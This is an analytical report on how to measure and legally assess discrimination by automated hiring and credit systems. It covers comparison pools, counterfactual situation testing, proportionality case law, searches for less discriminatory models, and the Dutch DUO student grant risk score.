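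women's share of rejected applicants = 740 / 1,300 = 0.57

women's share of advancing applicants = 260 / 700 = 0.37

demographic disparity = 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20

The conditional version repeats this calculation among people who share an attribute, such as the job they applied for. In engineering, women are 100 of the 500 rejected applicants and 100 of the 500 who advance, so the disparity is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. In administration, they are 640 of the 800 rejected and 160 of the 200 who advance, so the disparity is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. An evaluator can combine the jobs by averaging the shares, weighted by the number of applicants for each job, and the disparity in this example is still zero.

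Wachter and colleagues illustrate the method with a well-known 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Yet no department showed a significant bias against women, who applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the public figures for six departments, women were 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. After weighting by department, they were 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, a slight advantage for women.

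European courts have sometimes used a cruder comparison, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. It requires the protected group to be more than half of the disadvantaged people and less than half of the advantaged ones. Berkeley's raw figures would not meet this test, because women were only 46% of those rejected. The test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees adopts a rule that disadvantages all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones, black employees are not a majority of those disadvantaged, so the test is not met.

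Demographic disparity closes this loophole, but its value still depends on the size of the group. If only 100 women had applied to the CV program alongside the 1,000 men, and 26% of the women had still advanced, the disparity would be 0.06 instead of 0.20. Evaluators should therefore report the selection rates with the disparity.

Splitting the data can also reveal a disparity that doesn't appear in the totals. Suppose 800 women and 200 men apply for engineering, and 45% of the women and 60% of the men advance. In administration, 200 women and 800 men apply, and 10% of the women and 32.5% of the men advance. Overall, 380 of the 1,000 women and 380 of the 1,000 men advance, although women advance at a lower rate than men in both jobs.

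Evaluators and employers both have reason to name the attributes that define the comparison groups before looking at the results. If they try enough ways of dividing people into groups, an evaluator will find a gap somewhere by chance, and an employer may find a division that hides a real gap.

### Is the job a legitimate condition?

The arithmetic cannot show whether the applicants should be split by job. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generative AI, makes this point about conditional parity in general. An analyst has to take the conditions from law or knowledge of the field.

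The choice of comparison group for the CV program depends on why it rejects so many applicants for administration. The employer may have had 500 interview places for engineers and 200 for administrators, and the program filled them with the highest scorers. In that case, women faced more competition because of the job they had chosen, and a court would have good reason to compare applicants within each job.

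But the employer may have set a pass mark of 60 for engineering and 75 for administration. A claimant can then challenge the higher mark for administration, the job that most women want, as a practice in its own right. That mark applies to 1,000 people, 800 of them women. A comparison within administration could not reveal the problem, because everyone there faces the same mark.

European equal pay law provides a parallel in Enderby (C-127/92, 1993), which Wachter and colleagues discuss. The comparison was between therapists, most of whom were women, and pharmacists in the health service. The Court could not have seen a difference in pay between the two professions if it had looked only at therapists. A claimant against the CV program would still have to persuade a court that applicants for engineering and administration are in comparable situations, which is harder when the jobs require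 different skills.

How people came to apply for each job also matters. If the employer's website recommended administration to women more often than to men with similar CVs, the employer helped to create the difference in which jobs men and women applied for. Splitting the results by job would then hide the effect of those recommendations.

The choice of comparison group also affects whether the employer has to justify a disparity. *PopResume* (2026), which introduces a dataset for testing AI CV screeners, separates disparities that arise through job-relevant factors, such as qualifications, from those that arise in other ways. It treats the first kind as permissible under US law. But in both the United States and Europe, the employer must prove that a factor is job related. If the evaluator controls for the factor in the initial comparison, the disparity it produces disappears and the employer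 never has to justify it. When it is unclear whether a factor is legitimate, the evaluator should therefore first report the disparity without controlling for that factor, then treat the factor as an explanation the employer has to prove.

According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), guidance from New York's financial regulator lets insurers choose whether to test with or without control variables. An insurer with a large raw disparity has a reason to include them, because they can reduce the measured disparity. The paper proposes limiting this choice by fixing a list of legitimate rating factors in advance.

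### Choosing an individual comparator

The same question arises when the comparison is between two people. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical university that grants tenure solely on the number of publications. Clara and Mike have each published 12 papers, and the university refuses them both tenure, so a comparison with Mike defeats her discrimination claim. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. If she would have published 18 papers as a man, her proper comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure.

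Mike is what the authors call a *ceteris paribus* comparator, one with all else equal. If x is the claimant's record and x′ the comparator's, the tester looks for someone from the other group for whom:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different the two records are, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator, one with the appropriate adjustments made. The tester finds him using a measure that also accounts for each person's sex, so that 12 papers by a mother can count as equivalent to 18 by a man.

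Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that d contains a normative judgment in either case, not that Vincent is always the better choice. The principle that similar people deserve similar treatment cannot determine who is similar, so no test built on it is neutral.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses the all-else-equal approach. It divides the facts about a candidate into merit features and protected attributes with their close proxies. The audit changes the protected attributes and proxies to those of the advantaged group, keeps the merit features the same, and scores the candidate again. If the decision changes, the audit flags it. On US census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the audit ranked highest found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers selected decisions by group membership.

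These results are less impressive than they look. Barach defined a harmed candidate as one whose rejection the same change would reverse, so the audit tested for cases that met its own definition. Barach also used census income data, treating earnings above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. Correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the groups to parity, because the merit features, which included weekly working hours, were associated with the protected attributes. European courts have heard cases for decades in which rules about part-time work disadvantaged women, so few would accept working hours as neutral without further argument.

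For the CV program, an all-else-equal test that changed only the applicant's sex would show no difference, because the program never receives that information. The evaluator would have to decide what else to change. For example, a woman with a two-year career break would get the same score if the evaluator left the break in her CV, but she might advance if the evaluator removed it.

### Counterfactual situation testing

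Álvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, turned the adjusted comparator into a procedure. They explain it with a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's salary and account balance. A woman whom the bank has rejected complains of sex discrimination. The test has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects the facts that the bank uses. In the example, being a woman lowers both salary and balance, and a lower salary lowers the balance further.
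2. The tester generates the woman's counterfactual, the profile the model predicts if she had been a man. This means working out which part of her finances the model does not attribute to her sex, keeping that part fixed, and recalculating the rest. Her salary rises from $35,000 to $50,796, and her balance rises too.
3. The tester finds a control group of the k women whose finances are most like hers, and a test group of the k men whose finances are most like her counterfactual's. All of them are real applicants in the bank's data.
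4. The tester subtracts the share of the test group that the bank rejected, pₜ, from the share of the control group that it rejected, p꜀. A positive difference suggests discrimination.
5. The tester checks how far chance could explain the difference by calculating a lower limit for it.

At the usual 5% significance level, the lower limit is:

(p꜀ − pₜ) − 1.645 × √([p꜀(1 − p꜀) + pₜ(1 − pₜ)] / k)

If the bank rejected 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men, the difference in rejection rates is 0.40 and its lower confidence limit is 0.13. The lower limit is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

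Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where the tester looks for men whose finances are like the woman's actual finances. The authors compared the two methods in two experiments. With groups of 15, they flagged the following numbers of people:

| | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Loans: women | 55 | 288 |
| Law school: non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
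| Law school: women | 77 | 78 |

The loan experiment used 5,000 simulated applicants, 1,712 of them women, with a financial penalty for women built into the data. In the cases that only the counterfactual method flagged, the bank had on average rejected 92% of the women in the control group. It had rejected 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals. The bank therefore treated women and men with similar finances much alike. The counterfactual method flagged these cases because it compared the women with men who had the higher salaries and balances that the women would have had without the penalty.

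The second experiment used real survey data on 21,790 law school applicants, but its admission rule, based on grades and test scores, was invented for the study. The adjusted comparator made a large difference for race but almost none for sex. Counting only statistically significant results, ordinary testing flagged 57 women and testing with the adjusted comparator flagged 43. The effect of the adjustment presumably depends on how strongly the causal model connects a characteristic with the facts behind the decision.

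The paper also uses the law school data to examine the problem in Parris. Testing for race and sex separately and requiring evidence of both flagged 8 non-white women, while treating non-white women as their own group flagged 130. The paper acknowledges that some difference was to be expected, since the two procedures set different conditions. Even so, a court or evaluator that insists on separate tests could miss most of these women.

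The method could help with the part of section 19 that requires the claimant to have suffered the disadvantage personally. But its results are only as reliable as the causal model. In the loan experiment, the researchers knew the true size of the penalty because they had chosen it. A real bank would dispute the size of any penalty, and perhaps its existence. The paper argues that a model need not be the ground truth as long as the stakeholders agree on it. That may work in a voluntary audit, but opponents in litigation have a strong incentive to disagree.

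They also concede that the approach "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy", because the tester starts from a model in which sex already affects the applicant's finances. They reply that a positive result is only prima facie evidence, and that the bank can still justify using salaries and balances.

The margin of error can also be misleading. When the bank has rejected every woman in the control group and none of the men in the test group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though about 30 applicants are too few to support that much certainty.

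### The objection that race and sex cannot be switched

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) raises a more basic objection, that any test imagining the same person with a different race or sex rests on a mistaken idea of discrimination. Such tests look for the effect of changing the race of a person who is "otherwise identical", but race is a social category that affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. On this view, someone who differed from a black applicant only in being white would not show what it is to be white in that society.

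Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. On this view, no causal measurement could establish by itself that an act was discriminatory. One would also need an account of the practices that make up the racial category, and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires given those practices.

This challenges established methods. In audit studies, researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a signal of race, such as the name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard these studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. US courts have used similar language. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, discussed in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the court considered whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different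 race "and everything else had been the same".

One reply is that an audit study only needs to change what the employer believes about an applicant's race, not the race itself, and a different name on a CV can do that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers in causal inference, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether the two are the same. Either way, the reply is of little use for indirect discrimination, where a practice can disadvantage people whose race or sex nobody has perceived.

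Other researchers accept that race affects many facts about a person and use path-specific methods to separate the effects. They draw a diagram of the routes by which race influences a decision, for example through education or neighbourhood, and count only the routes they consider unfair. A companion essay in Phenomenal World (2019) allows that in theory this might meet the challenge. Álvarez and Ruggieri offer a third reply, the adjusted comparator. They agree with Kohler-Hausmann that holding everything else equal is often wrong, but they want to improve causal models and object that she offers no alternative to them.

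The last two replies still rely on moral judgments that Kohler-Hausmann says no measurement can replace. Someone has to decide which routes are unfair, or which of Clara's missing papers to attribute to motherhood. But a causal diagram makes those judgments visible, so the other side can dispute them. The objection is also weaker against comparisons between groups, because an evaluator can count how many women and men advance without imagining any of them as someone else. It regains its force when the evaluator holds job, education or experience constant, because each of these may be part of how sex affects a working life.

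### Conditional estimation parity

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) proposes a different comparison, based on UK law, between the errors a model makes about each group. It argues that a difference in scores may reflect a real difference between people, which the law sometimes permits, or a mistake in the model, for which the modeller is responsible.

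For each applicant, the error ε is the probability that the model estimates minus the true probability. Conditional estimation parity holds when:

E[ε | A, X] = E[ε | X]

E stands for the average, A for the applicant's group, and X for legitimate features such as relevant experience. Among applicants with the same legitimate features, the average error must be the same for every group.

Suppose equal numbers of women and men with the same experience apply for administration, and each has a 50% chance of being suitable. The program estimates 50% for the men and 40% for the women. It breaches the condition because its estimates are accurate on average for men but 10 points too low for women. If the true chances were 50% for men and 40% for women, the same estimates would satisfy the condition. An estimate of 45% for everyone would then breach it, despite treating the groups equally, because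 it would be 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women. When there is no true difference between the groups, the condition is the same as requiring equal average scores for applicants with the same legitimate features.

The true probability is difficult to establish because it comes from a process that nobody observes, as the authors acknowledge. They call it the true data-generating process, and it connects people's characteristics with the outcome the model is supposed to predict. For example, an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and even then it may have only managers' ratings, which can underrate women.

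The paper suggests that courts reason similarly when they consider what a proper decision would have looked like. It applies its framework to a Finnish case in which a bank's credit scoring ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers. On the paper's reading, the tribunal concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between these groups, so the paper could treat the difference in scores as an error by the bank's model. But the tribunal had not measured the true probabilities, and the analysis uses the tribunal's legal finding in their place. The formula therefore explains the tribunal's reasoning better than it could have predicted the result.

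The condition therefore assumes that each applicant has a true probability, that the employer is predicting something it may legitimately use, and that someone has already identified the legitimate features. The last assumption raises again the question of whether to split the results by job.

It also fits the employer's justification better than the claimant's proof of disadvantage. A minimum height rule disadvantages women even if the employer measures everyone's height perfectly. Sargeant and Magnusson themselves note that a UK claimant does not have to prove the reason for the disadvantage, so she does not have to show that an error caused it. Estimation errors matter more when the employer defends its program as an accurate guide to who can do the job.

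### What data can decide

Data can narrow most of these choices, but each leaves a question for a court or regulator.

| Choice | What data can show | What remains a legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | Who saw the advertisement, who applied and who met each requirement | How far the challenged practice reaches |
| Splitting by job | Vacancies, pass marks and how applicants came to each job | Whether the job is a legitimate condition or part of the practice |
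| The individual comparator | Who has a similar record, and which facts are associated with sex | Which facts to hold constant |
| Combined characteristics | Outcomes for each combination, if the numbers are large enough | Whether the law recognises the combination |
| True differences | How the people hired went on to perform | Whether the measure of performance is acceptable |

An evaluator can also check how much the choice of pool matters by calculating the result under every comparison that either side could reasonably defend. If women are worse off in all of them, the employer gains little by arguing about the pool. For the CV program, the disparity is 0.20 in one comparison and zero in another, so the choice of pool could decide the case. The evaluator should report both figures, along with the number of vacancies and the pass mark for each job.

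## Justification, proportionality and the search for alternatives

Suppose a court compares all 2,000 applicants, and the employer therefore has to justify the CV program's 18-point gap. The classic European test for justification comes from Bilka (170/84, 1986). A German department store gave part-time staff a pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years, a condition that excluded far more women than men. The store wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the condition met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The UK Supreme Court used very similar words in Homer (2012), which Sargeant and Magnusson discuss.

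### Legitimate aim

*Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022), a study for the European Commission, finds that the Court of Justice accepts most aims fairly easily and is stricter about the means. The Court has accepted aims such as preventing fraud, reducing absenteeism and presenting a religiously neutral image to customers.

Saving money alone is not a sufficient justification, even in an economic crisis. The aim must also be unrelated to the protected characteristic, and the employer needs evidence that the need is genuine. In CHEZ (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about 1.70 metres in other districts. The company gave tampering as its reason. The Court held that the company had to prove at least that tampering had occurred,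 how common it was, and that a major risk of it remained in that district.

Hiring people who will do the job well is clearly a legitimate aim for the employer using the CV program. The employer could support it with records of failed hires and of how many applications its recruiters have to read. But the program serves that aim only through its target variable, the outcome the vendor trained it to predict. If the target is length of service, the employer has to explain why it needs people who stay a long time. The vendor's design documents can show why the vendor chose that target, but no data can settle whether long service matters more than good work.

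### Suitability

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. In Hütter (C-88/08, 2009), an age discrimination case, a measure with a plausible aim failed this test. Austria ignored work experience gained before the age of 18 when it set the pay of some public employees. One stated aim was to help young people with vocational training into work. But the rule applied to employees regardless of their age when hired, so the Court found it unsuitable for that aim.

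The employer must also pursue the aim consistently. In WABE and Müller (C-804/18 and C-341/19, 2021), one of the employers was a childcare company that banned religious symbols at work. The company had asked the claimant to remove her headscarf, but it had also asked another employee to remove a Christian cross, which counted in its favour. By the same reasoning, an employer would struggle to defend a program that marks candidates down for career breaks if managers ignored the scores of candidates they knew.

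A developer can produce a lot of evidence on suitability by comparing scores with later performance and testing how much each feature contributes. Sargeant and Magnusson also want a credible reason why each feature would affect the outcome. Hair length is correlated with sex, for example, but there is no good reason to think it affects whether someone repays a loan. A postcode can help an insurer predict flood damage, but it should not affect a university's view of an applicant's merit. The developer can measure these correlations, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is credible and the link strong enough.

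### Is accuracy a justification?

The employer might try to justify its program by arguing that it needs good staff, that the program identifies them more accurately than its recruiters did, and that the gap is a by-product of accurate prediction.

Accuracy matters because a program that predicts no better than chance is not suitable for any legitimate aim, and Sargeant and Magnusson treat efforts to improve accuracy as relevant to proportionality. But accuracy, like equal error rates, is only as meaningful as the recorded outcomes it is measured against, and acting on predictions can make those records worse. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who stop people with an immigrant background more often than others, so their records overstate that group's share of crime. A model trained on those records may seem accurate partly because police who follow its predictions keep looking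 in the same places.

The records also leave out how rejected applicants would have performed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may misrepresent a system's performance. If the CV program wrongly rejects women who have taken career breaks, the employer never sees their work and so has no performance data that would reveal the mistake.

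Even a real correlation may not be an acceptable basis for a decision. In the Finnish credit-scoring case, the tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that this meant assessing the applicant's own finances and credit history, and that a lender could not rely solely on statistics about other people. Taken to its extreme, this objection would rule out most statistical prediction. The narrower lesson is that a correlation with group membership is a poor defence when the decision maker could have collected better evidence about the individual, as in this case, where the bank had not asked about the applicant's income.

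Accuracy is therefore evidence of suitability, but it doesn't show that the employer needed this program rather than a less harmful one.

### Necessity

A measure is necessary only if no less harmful measure would achieve the same aim. In Achbita (C-157/15, 2017), a company dismissed a woman who insisted on wearing an Islamic headscarf at work. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to check whether the company, without taking on an additional burden, could have offered her a post with no visual contact with customers instead of dismissing her.

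An employer can prepare for this question by keeping a record of the alternatives it considered. For the CV program, these might include versions without certain features, different pass marks and structured interviews. The record should give the gap between groups, the performance and the cost for each alternative. It cannot show how much extra cost or lost performance the employer should accept.

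Tobler notes that the Court sometimes applies the test less strictly to national social and employment policy, where member states have broad discretion. A private employer has less reason to expect such deference.

### Balance

A measure can be necessary and still do too much harm. In CHEZ, the Court told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the harm was too great even if the company had no other equally effective way to prevent tampering. Mounting the meters high up made it hard for residents to check their consumption and stigmatised the whole district. The company could not justify the practice if these disadvantages were disproportionate to its aims.

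Tobler finds that the Court seldom reaches this stage. The stage matters for software, though, because a small benefit to each decision maker can come with a large total harm. If many employers in one industry use the same CV program, a woman it marks down may be unable to find work there at all. An evaluator can count the people the program rejects and the employers that use it, but there is no agreed way to weigh a hundred lost interviews against a slightly better workforce.

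### Business necessity in the United States

The employer in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971) required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for better jobs. These requirements excluded many more black applicants than white ones, and the employer had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The US Supreme Court held that they were unlawful even without discriminatory intent, because they lacked business necessity.

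If the employer proves business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an alternative that would have served the same goal and that the employer could have found without undue hardship. This test is therefore much the same as the European necessity test, except that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. US law has no separate stage for weighing the benefit against the harm.

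It is unclear how much cost a firm must accept to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, find that courts do not expect firms to bear significant costs, but also do not let firms reject an alternative merely because it costs something. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs. In 2023, before the federal government retreated from disparate impact, the department said that some increase in cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

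### How much performance may an alternative lose?

If every alternative is another version of the same software, the search becomes an optimization problem:

minimize gap(h), subject to performance(h) ≥ t

Here h is a model the employer could use, gap(h) is the difference in selection rates, and t is the lowest performance that still serves the employer's aim.

Suppose the CV program takes account of how long applicants have worked without a break, and the vendor tests a version that ignores this. Experienced recruiters rate all 2,000 applicants as suitable or unsuitable, and the vendor counts how often each version matches the recruiters' ratings.

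| | Current program | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Men who advance | 440 (44%) | 450 (45%) |
| Women who advance | 260 (26%) | 330 (33%) |
| Gap | 18 points | 12 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 77% |

Dropping the feature removes a third of the gap, although the impact ratio is still below four-fifths. The new version is a valid alternative if 75% accuracy is enough, but not if the employer needs 78%. If 75% is enough, the employer cannot easily show that it needs the feature. The question of whether two versions are close enough also comes up in practice. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of established algorithmic fairness programs, researchers asked teams what makes two versions of a model "interchangeable or similarly good".

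Accuracy may not even be the right measure of what the employer would lose. The new version advances 80 more people and makes 20 more mistakes. If x is the increase in the number of suitable people who advance, then the number of unsuitable people who advance rises by 80 − x, and:

x − (80 − x) = −20, so x = 30

The less accurate version therefore finds 30 more suitable applicants, but it also leads to 50 more interviews with unsuitable ones. A wasted interview and a missed candidate lower the accuracy figure equally. An employer that struggles to fill vacancies might well prefer the less accurate version. An employer that can hold only 700 interviews would have to raise the pass mark and measure everything again.

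The loss of accuracy could also be due to chance. Suppose the two versions disagree on 200 applicants, and the current program is right on 110 of them and the new version on 90. The difference of 20 is only 1.4 standard deviations (20/√200). This uncertainty counts against the employer in the EU and the UK, but against the plaintiff in the United States.

### Model multiplicity

A vendor can often change the gap without dropping any features. Training usually involves randomness, for example in the choice and order of the training records. Hays and colleagues explain that repeating the same procedure can therefore produce models that are about equally accurate but have different gaps. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The vendor could train many versions, discard those below the accuracy threshold, and use the one with the smallest gap.

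The search for alternatives has quickly diminishing returns, although critics object that it need never end because the next version might always be better. If the models' gaps are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties, the chance that the next model has a smaller gap than all n before it is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 61 after 60 models.

Hays and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. A firm can stop when:

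b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

Here c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If training another version of the CV program costs €200 and the employer values each percentage-point reduction at €10,000, it can stop searching once the expected reduction is no more than 0.02 points. The employer does not know the true expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The employer could show this limit to a court as evidence that its search was reasonable.

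The researchers tested the method on public credit and housing data. In every combination of dataset and model type, the average gain from one more model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. In several combinations, it was tiny after fewer than ten.

These results make it hard to defend a refusal to search on grounds of cost. But the guarantee covers only repetitions of a training procedure that the firm has fixed in advance, so the employer would not learn from it whether better data or another target variable would reduce the gap further. The rule also requires the employer to assign a numerical weight to the disadvantage to women, and an employer that chooses a low weight can stop searching almost immediately.

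Another problem is that the smallest measured gap may be partly due to chance in the test data, in which case that version's true gap is probably larger. Hays and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing measured disparity from true disparity. A vendor should also check the version it chooses on data it did not use to make the choice.

### Why the best model can be hard to find

Finding a less discriminatory model is often easy, but proving that none exists can be very hard. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) shows that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a firm with full information about the population. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody has found a fast method that solves every case. The number of ways to choose which types of applicant advance doubles with each added type, so with 30 types there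 are more than a billion.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real searches will be easier. Hays and colleagues note that it may be possible to find the least discriminatory model among some simpler types. An approximate answer may also be enough. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* argues that a firm whose model is within a small margin of the best possible one need not worry that a plaintiff will produce a less discriminatory model.

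The hardness result affects the parties differently. A US plaintiff who finds a better model can present it, and the court can check its performance. A European employer has to show that there was no adequate alternative, and there may be no short proof of that. Courts do not demand mathematical certainty, so in practice the employer needs a well-documented search.

### Scaling laws for plaintiffs

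A US plaintiff may find it impossible to build an alternative model. Few claimants have the data and computing power needed, and vendors often withhold their models or data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues therefore propose that the plaintiff show a better model exists without training it.

Their method relies on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, which is the set of models whose gap cannot be reduced without losing performance. If the contested model is on the frontier, every less discriminatory alternative performs worse. If it is far from the frontier, the employer could have reduced the gap without losing performance.

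Researchers usually trace the frontier by training many models as large as the contested one, which is even more expensive than building a single alternative. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that lets a plaintiff use small models instead:

lowest loss at gap Δ ≈ C₁ + C₂/N^α + C₂/D^β + s(Δ)

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training data. The last term, s(Δ), is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. Because N and D do not appear in s(Δ), a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

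The plaintiff would proceed as follows:

1. She obtains the test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D for the contested model.
2. She trains small models with varying penalties for the gap between groups, and plots the loss and gap of each.
3. She fits the formula's seven constants to the best of these models. In principle, seven models are enough.
4. She puts the contested model's N and D into the formula and compares that model with the resulting frontier.

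If the CV program had a gap of 18 points and the frontier included a program with the same loss and a gap of 12 points, a claimant could argue that the employer could have avoided 6 points of the gap.

The proof measures fairness only by demographic parity, and it makes the strong assumption that group membership is independent of the other information about a person. This assumption excludes the usual route to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral feature such as a career break is associated with sex. The researchers relaxed it in their experiments, and the formula still fitted well, though not perfectly. But they used 10,000 synthetic records and varied only the size of the model, not the amount of data.

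Several sets of constants fitted the same results, which would give an employer's expert plenty of grounds to challenge the method. The researchers call the method conservative, meaning that the contested model is at least as far from the frontier as estimated. Yet they also suggest that a plaintiff may choose a curve that lies entirely below her observed models, which makes the contested model look worse. They do not know whether courts would accept the method as proof of an alternative. It might still help a plaintiff persuade a judge to order the vendor to disclose more data.

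### A statistical test of whether an alternative exists

An alternative might look better only by chance. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), Liu and Molinari proposed statistical tests of whether an algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative, and of whether it is best to exclude a particular feature completely. In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the first test to cases where many outcomes are missing.

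For the CV program, each possible decision rule would produce three numbers: its error rate for women, its error rate for men, and the gap in selection rates. The combinations that rules can achieve form a solid region in three-dimensional space. The combinations at least as good as the current program's on all three form a box. If the region and the box meet only at the current program's point, there is no alternative. The test estimates how much the region and the box overlap.

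The test assumes that no alternative exists and rejects this assumption if the overlap is large enough. At the 5% level, with a large sample, it should wrongly report an alternative in at most 5% of cases where none exists. Because failing to find an alternative does not prove that none exists, the test is more useful to a US plaintiff than to a European employer trying to prove necessity.

To deal with missing outcomes, the test in the 2026 paper assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest. This assumption is doubtful in hiring, because interviewers notice things that the data do not record.

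The other approach avoids this assumption by treating the current program as right about every applicant whose outcome is unknown. If an alternative still does better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes are, so the employer cannot defend its program by pointing to the missing data. Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single rule that, judged this way, makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap. They are still developing a statistical test for this approach. They have not yet applied either method to real data, and their software is unfinished.

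Under the test, an alternative must be at least as accurate as the original for both groups. The version of the CV program without the employment feature would not qualify, because if overall accuracy falls from 78% to 77%, it must fall for women or for men. A court that tolerates small losses of accuracy could accept an alternative that the test excludes. The test also covers every possible rule that uses the same inputs, including rules too complicated for any vendor to find with reasonable effort.

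### Alternatives to using a model

All these methods compare one model with another. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that a search for a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace the search for less discriminatory alternatives, which may include not using an algorithm at all. The Court took a similarly broad view in Achbita when it suggested that the company might have kept its dress rule and changed the employee's job. The Dutch student grant agency failed to examine alternatives to the risk profile it used to select students for checks.

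The employer with the CV program could ask applicants to do a short sample of the work, or have recruiters read every application without seeing the dates of employment. It could also draw lots among everyone who meets the basic requirements, which would give qualified women and men the same chance of an interview. The employer would have to try some of these methods to learn how well they work, because the program's training data contain no record of them.

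## How courts and equality bodies have judged algorithms

Courts and tribunals have rarely ruled on whether an algorithm discriminates, and in 2025 Sargeant and Magnusson knew of only a handful of such judgments worldwide. Several of the European decisions come from equality bodies, which are public institutions that assess discrimination complaints. Their findings are often not legally binding. The best-documented case, about Dutch student grants, ended in a government apology before anyone had applied the whole legal test.

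### The Dutch student grant score

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. In 2024, the basic grant for vocational students was about €297 a month for those living away and €91 for those living at home. Some students claimed the larger amount while living at home. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to help choose whom to investigate, usually through an unannounced home visit.

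The score came from rules written by people, not from a trained model. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains that the score ran from 0 to 180 and used three facts about each student. Younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher, because DUO thought they were more likely to be living at home. DUO then applied a weight for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest vocational levels, 1.1 for the two higher ones, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

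If four students had the same score of 70 for age and distance, these weights would give them final scores of 84, 77, 70 and 56. The first student would be in the "very high" risk category, which began at 80, and the university student, with 56, would be "average".

DUO employees worked through the list and chose students to visit using further criteria, such as living with a relative or sharing a small home with many people. They generally left out students who lived alone or in student housing. DUO did not use the score to decide who was abusing the grant.

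In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom 32 lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer are not a representative sample of those DUO checked, so this could not prove a disparity, but it prompted the minister to stop the profiling and commission research. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was already known in 2010 that DUO employees selected mainly vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits.

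### What the audits measured

DUO commissioned *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Statistics Netherlands supplied the foundation with group totals based on where students and their parents were born. The table shows how likely each outcome was for students with a non-European migration background, relative to students of Dutch origin.

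| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The score rated them high risk | 2.0 times as likely | 0.9 times as likely |
| DUO selected them for a check | 6.2 times as likely | 3.6 times as likely |

In 2014, DUO selected about 3.2% of the students with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no abuse.

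The score did not use anyone's origin, but it produced a disparity in 2014 because two of its criteria, education level and distance from parents, were proxies for origin. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of all grant recipients that year, but 63% of recipients at the lowest vocational levels and 13% of recipients at university. They also tended to live closer to their parents. They were older on average, which reduced the disparity but did not cancel out the other two effects.

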